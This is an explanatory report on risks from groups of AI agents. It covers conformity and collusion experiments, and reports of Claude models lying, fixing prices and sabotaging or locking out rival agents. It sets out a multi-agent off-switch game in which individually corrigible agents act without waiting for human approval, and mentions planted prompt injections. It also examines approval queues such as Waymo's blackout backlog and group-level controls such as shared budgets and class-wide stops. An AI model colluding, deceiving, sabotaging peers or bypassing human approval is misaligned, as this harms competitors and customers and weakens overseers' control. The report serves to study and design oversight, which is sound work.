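The ethics gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings, but so did the organisations' business advantage. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in groups, and the gap stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's, while the two GPT models showed little or none. Their results are not necessarily reassuring, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even alone, and GPT-5 Mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

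The experiment shows that whether a single agent's good result carries over to a group depends on the model and the task. It cannot show how often groups of current models behave worse in ordinary work, because all of the models tested date from 2025 and the researchers chose tasks in which unethical choices could improve business results.

### Following the majority

Conformity can also change how a model behaves in a group. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 copies of a language model. Each agent supported one of two options, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. At each step, a randomly chosen agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which option to support.

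Let m be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. The agents' choices closely fitted this formula:

chance of choosing the first opinion = ½ [1 + tanh(β (m + h))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own preference for the first opinion. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time. That falls to 6 per cent when 95 per cent of the others support the second opinion.

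A large group that starts from such a majority will settle with about 94 per cent supporting the second opinion, although every member leans towards the first. It will return to the first opinion only if support for the second falls below about 72 per cent. When β is 2, a group can get stuck like this if h is below about 0.27. When β is 1 or less, it cannot get stuck at any value of h.

De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. By their formula, groups could get stuck on the opinion they would not normally favour for more than 60 per cent of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent with a small Gemini model and about 30 per cent with GPT-5 Mini. Simulations that began with 95 per cent of agents holding the disfavoured opinion largely matched these predictions.

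The researchers also added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. In one case, 35 of these agents converted a group of 50, which kept its new opinion after they left. When the topic was renewable energy, even 225 of them had only a temporary effect.

These agents had good reason to follow the majority, because they saw only a list of opinions, with no arguments or evidence. They had no memory, and the researchers turned off or minimised the models' reasoning. Some of the pairs were matters of taste, such as cats or dogs. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents that can check facts and argue.

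A test of one agent can also help to predict a group's behaviour. De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h from individual agents' answers to different lists of opinions. A developer could do the same with a single copy of a model, but a standard test that never mentions other agents would not measure β.

### Experiments that invite the result

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect when agents exchanged arguments. Ten agents debated how to fix a faulty phone, and a moderator made the final decision. Software engineers in the group had found the real cause, a software defect, while analysts relied on customer reviews and favoured the wrong repair. The moderator chose the wrong repair in six of eight runs when analysts were the majority, but in only one of eight when engineers were.

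In another experiment, ten agents assessed a false news story. Seven searched popular sources, and three checked facts more carefully. A summarising agent called the story true in six of ten runs, which Huang and colleagues attribute to majority pressure. But in four of those six runs, more agents had judged the story fake than true. The popular sources' apparent authority may have swayed the summariser instead.

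Authority had a much clearer effect in a simulated medical case. One agent recommended the treatment that clinical guidelines supported, and the next, playing a senior doctor, recommended a worse one. When the last two agents in the chain read that the doctor was highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs, even though these agents also read that authorities can be mistaken. Without the description of the doctor's experience, the plan was right in all ten.

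The experiment shows that later agents in a chain may fail to correct such a bad recommendation. A developer could also find this weakness by giving a single agent the patient's record and the doctor's advice. The experiment cannot show how often such a recommendation would arise by itself, because the researchers had instructed the "doctor" to be biased.

The paper's evidence on collusion depends even more on how the researchers set up the agents. Three sellers with identical products and costs set prices over ten rounds and could message each other. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also favoured long-term profit, and in three of five when the sellers also had a patient, reward-seeking persona. That persona encouraged behaviour that sustains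 collusion, and chance could explain differences this small.

In a fifth experiment, three agents each needed ten hours on a shared processor, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage could move another to the front of the queue. The first agent used this power in four of six runs, always to help the third agent. When moving another agent was free, the first and third agents tended to use up all the cheap hours, and the second could not afford to finish. The reason recorded in one log was "Creating an ally". But the second agent was already next in line, so the third was the only one whose position the first could improve. A fee of $80 per use made lasting alliances less common, which suggests that changing the rules of a shared system can work better than testing each agent for fairness.

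### Groups compared at equal effort

A group may seem more capable than a single agent only because it uses more computing power. In its study of multi-agent systems, Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. With the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21.

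The group used 27 million tokens and the separate agents used 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, which is where the separate agents were told to look. Within the core code, both methods found roughly the same number of flaws per token, but mostly different ones, with only 12 in common. A test of separate agents would therefore have given a fair idea of the group's efficiency there, but not of which flaws it would find.

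Groups did worse than single agents in another of Anthropic's experiments. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups running other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Each figure comes from 400 runs, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

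Other problems arose only because several agents were present. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours.

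A test with one agent would not have provoked this conflict, because there would have been no rival. A monitor reading one agent's log could still have caught it, since disabling another user's account is suspicious no matter who does it.

In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. Without a way to coordinate, they kept asking to run their jobs, up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The agents' combined requests overwhelmed the system, but in a test of one agent, frequent requests might look merely inefficient.

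### What system cards test

AI companies usually publish their tests of a new model in a system card. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that these cards contained almost no tests of groups of agents. The exceptions were Vending-Bench Arena, in which models run competing vending-machine businesses, and some basic tests of multi-agent ability in Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

According to the newsletter Natural 20, the card for Mythos 5 also reports that a team of agents scored 93.3 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, and beat every single-agent version. That result shows how well the agents work together but doesn't show whether they cause harm together.

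The safety tests for agents focus on other risks. For Opus 5, Anthropic lists malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, automated influence operations, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5.1 covers the same areas. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the November card for those two models still has sections on influence campaigns and prompt injection. A developer can test for all of these risks with one agent.

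Vending-Bench Arena shows why group tests are useful. Anderson reports that Claude models often lied and formed illegal cartels during the test. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

However, success in one group test may not carry over to another. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in the company's other business simulations, Opus 4.8 still formed price-fixing cartels in 4 of 12 runs. Fable 5 did so in 9 of 12, and was the only model to propose price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. If the two Claude models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it dealt with other agents much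 more overall. Testers could check this by comparing how often each model proposes a cartel per message as well as per run.

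## Human approval and off-switches when many agents need them

Besides testing and monitoring agents, developers can train them to be corrigible, so that they ask a human when unsure and accept being switched off. This may work less well when there are other agents, even though each agent only has to consult the person in charge. An agent that would wait if it were alone may act first when another agent is involved, and a thousand agents that all wait may need more answers than people can give.

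### Why a single agent would wait

Suppose a software agent can launch an advertising campaign that it thinks is equally likely to gain $10,000 or lose $8,000. Launching at once has an expected value of $1,000. If the agent instead asks a manager who knows the true figure and never makes a mistake, the manager will approve the campaign only if it is profitable, so asking is worth $5,000. But if the manager decided by tossing a coin, asking would be worth only $500, and the agent would do better to launch.

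The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, formalises this reasoning. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch the agent off. The agent and the human each receive u if the action goes ahead and zero if it does not. The human knows u, but the agent has only a belief about it.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, use a version in which the human makes mistakes. The chance that the human approves an action is

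e^(u/b) / (1 + e^(u/b))

where b measures human error. When b is 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time, and an action worth −1 about 27 per cent of the time. If the agent's belief about u follows a bell curve with mean m and variance s², the agent is willing to wait if

|m| ≤ s² / (2b)

An agent with m at 0.48 and both s and b at 1 is just below the limit of 0.5, so it waits. Waiting is worth about 0.49, and acting is worth 0.48. If the agent were slightly more certain, with s at 0.9, the limit would fall to 0.405 and it would act without asking. If b rose to 1.1 instead, the limit would be about 0.45 and the agent would also act.

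An agent can therefore become less willing to wait as it learns more about what people want or comes to doubt their judgement. Such doubts can be reasonable, since people sometimes misjudge when to use an off-switch. OpenAI's staff did so on 27 June 2026, when they let a test run continue.

### When the effects of two agents add up

In the two-agent game, one human oversees both agents. Each agent decides whether to act, wait or switch off, without knowing what the other will choose. An agent is individually corrigible if it finds waiting at least as good as its other options when the other agent is off.

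The definition for a group uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is an equilibrium and, in every equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as acting or switching off. Agrawal and colleagues consider only equilibria in which agents do not choose at random.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group when the combined value of their actions is the sum of the separate values. Suppose two agents each run a campaign, in different countries and on separate budgets, so the values add up in this way. If agent 2 launches its campaign, that adds the same amount to agent 1's expected result whatever agent 1 does, so it doesn't affect agent 1's choice. The same is true if agent 2 waits for approval, because the human's chance of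 approving one campaign does not depend on the other. The proof holds for any number of agents and does not require beliefs to follow a bell curve.

### When two campaigns share a budget

The result can change when the agents' effects interact. In the paper's main example, a firm that runs both campaigns gives 40 per cent of its budget to the first and 60 per cent to the second:

value of both = 0.4 u₁ + 0.6 u₂

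When s and b are both 1, each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Each would therefore narrowly prefer to wait if the other were off. The table gives the value each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first. The two figures differ because the agents have different beliefs, although the actual profit would be the same for both.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
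|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, which raises its expected value from 0.03 to 0.10. Agent 1 keeps launching, because going back to waiting would lower its expected value from −0.10 to −0.18. Both launching is the only equilibrium, although each agent expects less from it than from both waiting.

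Agent 1 launches because waiting would let the manager run campaign 2 alone, which agent 1 expects to lose money. The threshold formula gives the same result. Once campaign 2 is running, adding campaign 1 changes the total by 0.4 u₁ − 0.4 u₂. Agent 1's belief about this change has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting is only 0.16.

The manager's unreliability also matters a lot. If b were 0.4, the manager would approve a campaign worth 1 about 92 per cent of the time, and agent 1's limit would rise to 0.4. Each agent would then prefer to wait even if it expected the other to launch.

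In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues described two countries' cyber-defence agents. Each agent receives 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it receives 4 and the other receives 2. Each agent does best by copying the other, so both waiting and both acting are equilibria. A credible promise to wait could prevent the worse equilibrium, but it would not help in the shared-budget example, where agent 1 gains by launching even if agent 2 is certain to wait.

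The examples prove that a group of corrigible agents can fail to be corrigible, but they don't show how often this happens. Agrawal and colleagues found failures with several other ways of combining effects, and call such failures "the norm". But small interactions mainly affect agents that are already close to the limit. If acting together adds 0.15 to the sum of the two values, an agent with a mean of 0.4 goes past the limit of 0.5, but one with a mean of 0.2 still waits.

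Apart from the additive case, the analysis covers only two agents and mostly assumes that their beliefs follow a bell curve. The agents know each other's beliefs, choose once and cannot communicate. Real agents may talk, learn from each other or never reach an equilibrium.

### A thousand requests at once

The game also assumes that the human answers immediately, however many agents ask. In practice agents may have to queue, and the delay reduces the value of waiting. For the agent with a mean of 0.48, a reduction of 0.01 would be enough to make acting the better choice. An agent that always waits, however large the reduction, would instead stand idle.

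Suppose 1,000 driverless vehicles each ask a remote operator for help once every ten hours on average, which makes about 1.7 requests a minute in total. Five operators who each handle one request a minute can easily keep up. If the requests are independent, more than five will arrive in less than 1% of minutes, and the operators will soon clear the backlog.

Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 1,000 vehicles send requests at once. The operators need 200 minutes to clear the queue, and the average vehicle waits about 100 minutes. Clearing it in ten minutes would take 100 operators, nearly all of whom would be idle on an ordinary day. As the variance formula for the shared database showed, a margin that suits independent requests can be far too small for correlated ones.

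Waiting can also harm others. The off-switch game assigns zero value to an inactive agent, but a vehicle that stops in a traffic lane blocks the vehicles behind it. The order in which a person answers the vehicles' requests therefore matters. If ten vehicles are stuck in one lane and the person answers the front one last, none of them can move until that last answer.

### San Francisco, December 2025

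A queue of this kind formed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that added to congestion in some places. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and said it was now adapting them to its current scale.

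Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals had failed by noon without causing the cars notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above usual, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its taxi service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company classed as needing outside help. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the approval backlog does not account for all of them.

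The requests surged because many cars met the same conditions and followed the same rule. Neither Waymo's account nor the city's suggests that the cars coordinated with each other.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles in the city between 2 p.m. and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so ending new rides did not quickly clear the streets. A disabled Waymo car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes.

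Emergency dispatchers who wanted Waymo to move its cars also had to wait. They made 31 calls to the company's emergency services hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

The surge in requests does not explain every blockage. A Waymo car was already in the way when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge.

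### More operators or better queues

Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Staffing may have been only part of the problem. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If 70 had been free in December and each answered one request a minute, they could have answered one request from each of the 829 cars in about 12 minutes. The trouble lasted much longer, so cars may have sent requests at one junction after another, or each answer may have taken more than a minute.

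The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests another possible cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He writes that companies often have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many to handle, which can make delays even longer than a shortage of staff would. Pictures from the power cut showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith points out that freeing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as independent.

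Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Waymo declined to give city supervisors its ratio of remote operators to vehicles at a March 2026 hearing, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The company had published its worldwide numbers two weeks earlier. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need human help. Without that rate, a regulator can't work out how many operators a fleet needs even on a normal day.

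Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there send fewer requests. This deals with the common cause once for the whole fleet, but humans then make fewer checks in unusual conditions. If there is a flaw in how the cars handle dark signals, many of them could make the same mistake.

Asking operators to answer faster could also lead to more errors. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past. There was no crash, and the findings do not mention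 a queue or time pressure. The car followed the wrong answer even though every company in the Senate inquiry had said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

Two large robotaxi stoppages in 2026 also had common causes, but probably not an approval queue. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped at once in Wuhan, China, on 31 March, trapping passengers for up to two hours. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports several rear-end collisions and attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop in place. Baidu had not published the specific cause by September, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (FintecDaily, 2026).

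If the explanation is right, the cars behaved much like Germany's solar inverters at 50.2 Hz, with each device giving the same cautious response to the same trigger. Industry analysts cited by TechNode (2026) thought that the stopping rule may not have accounted for how a large-scale failure would affect traffic.

A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide. A draft of a mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require a vehicle to control itself safely when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Cars would depend less on a remote operator but would have to make more of the difficult decisions alone.

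On 4 July, crowds and heavy traffic around a fireworks show in San Francisco stopped dozens of Waymo cars. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that cars idling in the gridlock had run out of battery power. An operator's approval would not have been enough to get those cars moving again.

Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California to set standards for extraordinary conditions, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). He wants companies to prove before deployment that their vehicles can cope with large crowds and changing traffic during major events. Such a test would need to include many vehicles and their support staff, because a single car with its own operator would never have to wait for one.

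## Rules written for the group

One kind of group rule requires a fleet to be tested together with its support staff. Others limit what agents may do in total, treat several agents as one, or control the places where agents meet. Each reduces reliance on at least one of the four assumptions behind per-agent rules: that agents act independently, that each identity is a separate actor, that agents cannot pass information to each other, and that harm is visible in a single agent's behaviour. But group rules also require someone to observe things that don't need to be observed under a per-agent rule.

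| Repair | Assumption it addresses | What someone must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | Independence | Every use of the shared resource, before it takes effect |
| Treating a linked group as one unit | One identity, one actor | Who belongs to the group and how far it extends |
| Limit on group size | Independence | All running agents, including those that other agents start |
| Random timing and varied models | Independence | The total load, and which model each agent runs |
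| Identity tied to an owner | One identity, one actor | The person or company behind each agent |
| Constraints where agents meet | No communication, and harm visible in one agent | Everything that passes through the meeting point |
| Stop for a whole class | Harm visible in one agent | Which agents belong to the class |

### A shared budget

A shared budget sits above the individual limits. *Agent Contracts* (2026) gives its basic condition, which is that the agents' combined use must not exceed the budget B:

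c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

Agents can exceed a shared budget even when they can see how much of it they have used. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave teams of three language-model agents a task with a limit of 20 commands per team. One agent planned the work, another ran commands and the third checked the result. Without enforcement, all five teams went over the limit, using between 57 and 72 commands. Showing the agents a live count lowered the median from 70 commands to 29, but four of five teams still went over. When the software refused the 21st command, no team went over, and the teams made about as much progress on the task. Each condition had only five runs, but a change from five violations to none would happen by chance only about once in 250 trials.

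A budget limits the use of only what it counts. In an earlier trial, Heng's safeguard made no difference because it counted entries in an internal ledger rather than the commands the teams were overusing.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a larger test, simulating 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000. Their company would accept up to $250,000 a day in losses it could not recover through cancellations or refunds. When a price alert prompted many agents to buy at once under individual limits, losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. Under the same individual limits, ten agents were safe, but 1,000 agents produced losses of 48 times the company's limit.

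Mohammadi then added a shared budget that charged each order 52 per cent of its value, an amount that actual losses would exceed only one time in 20. It refused any order that would take the total charges past $250,000. Losses stayed within the limit at every fleet size. A circuit breaker that stopped all agents once losses reached the limit did worse. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit with instant information and 2.2 times with a delay of 50 steps, because the agents had already made purchases they could not undo.

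The budget can also rely on the independence assumption. When Mohammadi made the shared event also reduce the recoverable part of each purchase from 75 to 25 per cent, losses exceeded the limit in 59 per cent of runs, with no sign of a problem in the ledger. Repricing the orders helped only if it happened almost immediately. With a delay of five steps in a 50-step rush, losses still exceeded the limit in 39 per cent of runs.

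Delegation creates another risk, since an agent could pass on an allowance and also keep it. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for language-model agents, prevents this by reducing the delegating agent's allowance by the amount the new agent receives. In an early version, an error in this calculation could increase the delegating agent's allowance, but the next release corrected it.

### $100,000 without review

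Suppose a company lets each of 200 agents spend $500 a day without review, so together they can spend up to $100,000 a day unreviewed. On an ordinary day, each agent has a one-in-five chance of making a single $500 purchase. If the agents act independently, they average 40 purchases a day, worth $20,000, with a standard deviation of 5.7 purchases.

The company adds a group budget of $30,000 a day, enough for 60 purchases, and any purchase beyond it waits for a reviewer. Ordinary demand would exceed 60 purchases on about one day in 3,600, so the budget would hardly ever delay anyone. With a correlation of 0.01 between agents, the budget would run out on about one day in 50, usually leaving only a few purchases waiting.

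The company also adds a trigger that counts purchases in each ten-minute period of an eight-hour day. The average is less than one purchase per period. If a sixth purchase arrives in the same period, the system holds it and all later purchases for half an hour while a person looks for a common cause. If the agents act independently, the trigger goes off by chance on about one day in 100.

| | Individual limits only | With the group budget | With the budget and the trigger |
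|---|---|---|---|
| Most that can leave unreviewed in a day | $100,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Most that can leave unreviewed in one ten-minute period | $100,000 | $30,000 | $2,500 |
| Delay on ordinary days | None | A few purchases wait on one day in 3,600 | Another three or four wait up to half an hour on one day in 100 |
| Delay when 120 agents have good reason to buy at once | None | 60 purchases wait about 2.5 hours on average | 115 wait half an hour, and 60 of them then wait about another 2.5 hours on average |

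The last row assumes that nobody bought anything earlier that day and that one reviewer takes five minutes per purchase. The reviewer could confirm that the reason is genuine and approve the remaining 60 purchases together. That would remove the queue, but a single mistake would release another $30,000.

The trigger cannot replace the budget, because five purchases in every ten-minute period add up to 240 a day, enough for all 200 agents to spend their full allowance without setting it off. A daily budget has a similar weakness over longer periods. A group that used the spare $10,000 every day would take $200,000 in 20 working days. A monthly budget of about $445,000 would reduce that loss to about $45,000 and, if days are independent, would have the same safety margin for ordinary purchases as the daily budget.

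Mohammadi's simulation had a similar pattern of delays. A budget equal to the company's loss limit let through all the routine orders before the rush but only 14 per cent of the orders during it. Routine orders then had to wait until the budget reset. Letting a person approve a limited number of extra orders raised the share that went through after the rush to 93 per cent. It also added $75,000 of possible losses that someone had knowingly accepted.

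A hard limit can also stop work halfway. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that usage limits can waste what an agent has already spent on an unfinished task. A company could reduce this waste by reserving enough of the budget for the whole task before the agent begins.

### Formation flights

Air traffic controllers routinely treat a group of aircraft as one unit. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Section 3. Military Formation Flight* defines a formation as several aircraft whose pilots have agreed in advance to navigate and report their position as one. In a standard formation, every aircraft stays within 1 mile of the leader horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.3135 Formation flights* limits civil aircraft to half a nautical mile horizontally.

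The FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control* tells controllers to handle a formation as a single aircraft and makes the leader and the other pilots responsible for the distances between them. Controllers usually keep aircraft 3 or 5 miles apart on radar, but because a formation needs more room than one aircraft, the FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar* adds 1 mile for a standard formation and 2 miles between two standard formations. Where the minimum is 5 miles, the leaders of two standard formations must therefore stay 7 miles apart, which leaves 5 miles between their nearest aircraft even if each is a mile closer to the other formation than its leader. For larger, nonstandard formations, controllers measure from the outermost aircraft or the edge of the airspace around the group.

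The rules also cover changes in membership. Two aircraft may join up if one pilot asks, both agree and one can see the other. An aircraft in a large military formation stops counting as a member if it strays beyond the approved distance at cruising altitude. Its pilot must then tell the leader and ask controllers for individual control.

An aircraft formation can be held to the standard of its least capable member. At high altitudes, controllers may keep suitably approved aircraft closer together vertically, but a formation qualifies only if every aircraft in it is approved. Most laws on vehicle platoons have no comparable requirement for brakes.

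This approach works only if the group declares itself. In a standard formation, only the lead aircraft transmits an identifying code, so controllers rely heavily on the pilots to report a problem inside the group. The approach could also suit truck platoons or a company's registered team of agents, but it will not catch agents that hide their connection, so it cannot replace the financial regulators' tests for common control or an agreement.

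### Group size, timing and variety

A size limit reduces the damage when agents turn out not to be independent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that platforms cap the number of sub-agents (agents started by another agent), their request rates, and their resource use. With at most 60 purchasing agents, the company in the example could not lose more than $30,000 a day without review, even without a shared ledger. However, it would also lose the work of the other 140 agents. The limit fails if agents can start others that the platform doesn't count, or if a large group splits across several platforms.

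Randomizing when each agent acts takes fewer resources. It prevents accidental surges, as with the agents that all retried a failed request at once, but agents with a joint plan can ignore it. It also works only where a delay does no harm, so it can't be used for emergency braking.

Running agents on different models reduces the correlation caused by sharing one. Suppose the 200 purchasing agents all run the same model and the correlation between any two is 0.1. The standard deviation of the number of purchases is then about 26, compared with 5.7 if the agents were uncorrelated. If the company divides the agents equally among four models, and agents with different models are uncorrelated, the standard deviation falls to about 14.

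Copies of one model can also make the same wrong guess. Heng describes a study in which Claude Haiku 5.5 had to name the current version of a shared setting from a log whose last entry was hidden. In 76 of 80 tasks, the model answered as if that entry had changed nothing, which was always wrong. A majority vote among copies would usually have given the same wrong answer.

Variety helps less when the common cause is in the agents' surroundings. Mohammadi examined 35 hidden instructions that researchers had planted in AgentDojo, a public security benchmark. On average, each instruction led 84 per cent of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action, even though they were working on different tasks.

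### Identities and deposits

Group limits on customers work only if one customer cannot pose as several. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent an unforgeable identifier, registered in a central directory and tied to a verified legal owner. Agents that other agents create would need one too. Whoever runs the directory would have to verify owners well enough to notice when several companies belong to the same person. Even then, the directory would not reveal an agreement between unrelated owners.

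Tomašev and colleagues would also require a deposit before an agent takes on important tasks, and its owner would lose the deposit if the agent acted maliciously or negligently. Requiring a deposit makes it expensive to abandon a bad reputation and start again under a new name. But *Tempting the Agent* (2026) uses an economic model to suggest that larger deposits may both deter cheating and make honest work more expensive.

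Some software can detect false identities without a directory. In the simulated market of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), one seller used many easily created identities to post fraudulent listings. A guardian agent trained for the purpose still detected many of them when most of the listings were fraudulent. Its opponents in training ran a fixed model, so the result doesn't show how it would cope with sellers that adapt.

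### Constraints where agents meet

*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that developers should put the most important constraints outside the agents. Its argument starts with training, which can score only observed behaviour. A model that always follows a rule can therefore receive the same score as one that follows it only when it might be caught, so the developer cannot tell from training which kind of model they have.

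In a group, agents often monitor other agents, and many interactions go unchecked. If each agent complies only when it expects to be caught, the group is only as safe as its least observed channel. Baum and colleagues conclude that mandatory constraints belong at "interfaces, protocols, resource boundaries", where engineers can verify them without trusting the agents on either side. They want each constraint to have a core of explicit rules, because a learned monitor may have blind spots that a capable agent can find.

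They accept that this will not work for everything. Engineers can block a payment above a set amount, but they cannot list every misleading way to present a fact. Constraints can also reduce performance, and Baum and colleagues expect competing companies to avoid such losses unless regulation prevents it.

Their paper makes an argument without testing it, but Heng's experiment supports part of that argument, since the teams reliably kept to the limit only when the software enforced it.

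The Hugging Face incident supports the argument less clearly. Baum and colleagues cite it as a case of agents gathering in an unmonitored gap, but that gap, the shared package service, was itself a meeting point. A constraint at a meeting point therefore has to cover everything agents can do there, including unintended uses.

Companies already use meeting points to control spending. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that carries a company's requests to AI models and records each person's spending on each model. If a person's budget for one family of models runs out, the gateway can block that family and leave the others available. It cannot control requests that bypass it.

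### Stopping a whole class

A class-wide stop uses evidence from one agent to halt others that have not yet shown signs of trouble. OpenAI is building one for its evaluations. The operator needs an accurate list of the agents in the class and of any work they have passed on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an agent coordinating others pass shutdown signals on to them, and that every agent have a limited lifespan in case the signal doesn't reach it. Tomašev and colleagues also call for a safe way to resume work if the stop proves unnecessary.

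Stopping everything can itself cause harm, as the 50.2 Hz rule could have done. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts so much power to its own computing that the desalination plants shut down. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which supply most of the country's drinking water and take days to recover. An operator therefore needs a replacement for any essential service before using the stop.

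Gradual measures can reduce this danger. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with higher fees or rate limits for the agents involved, and pausing all non-essential activity only in severe cases. But a stop triggered by visible losses may come too late, as Mohammadi's circuit breaker showed.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues combine most of these repairs in a proposal for markets in which AI agents trade services with one another. It has four layers:

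| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market design | Monitored gateways between groups of agents, owner-linked identities, deposits, circuit breakers |
| Baseline agent safety | Resistance to attack, reliable shutdown, a separate sandbox for each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Live tracking of risks to the whole market, independent human overseers, staged attacks |
| Regulation | Liability for collective harm, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards |

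The market would also charge agents for harm they cause others. For example, near-duplicates in a shared database make searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so an agent would pay a high fee if 95 per cent of the material it added was redundant, and a low one if the material was new and verifiable.

Tomašev and colleagues expect the layers to give robust protection if their failures are largely uncorrelated, which again assumes independence. If each layer misses one attack in ten and the misses are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. But if 1 per cent of attacks exploit a weakness that all the layers share, such as reliance on the same AI model for every judgement, at least one in 100 gets through.

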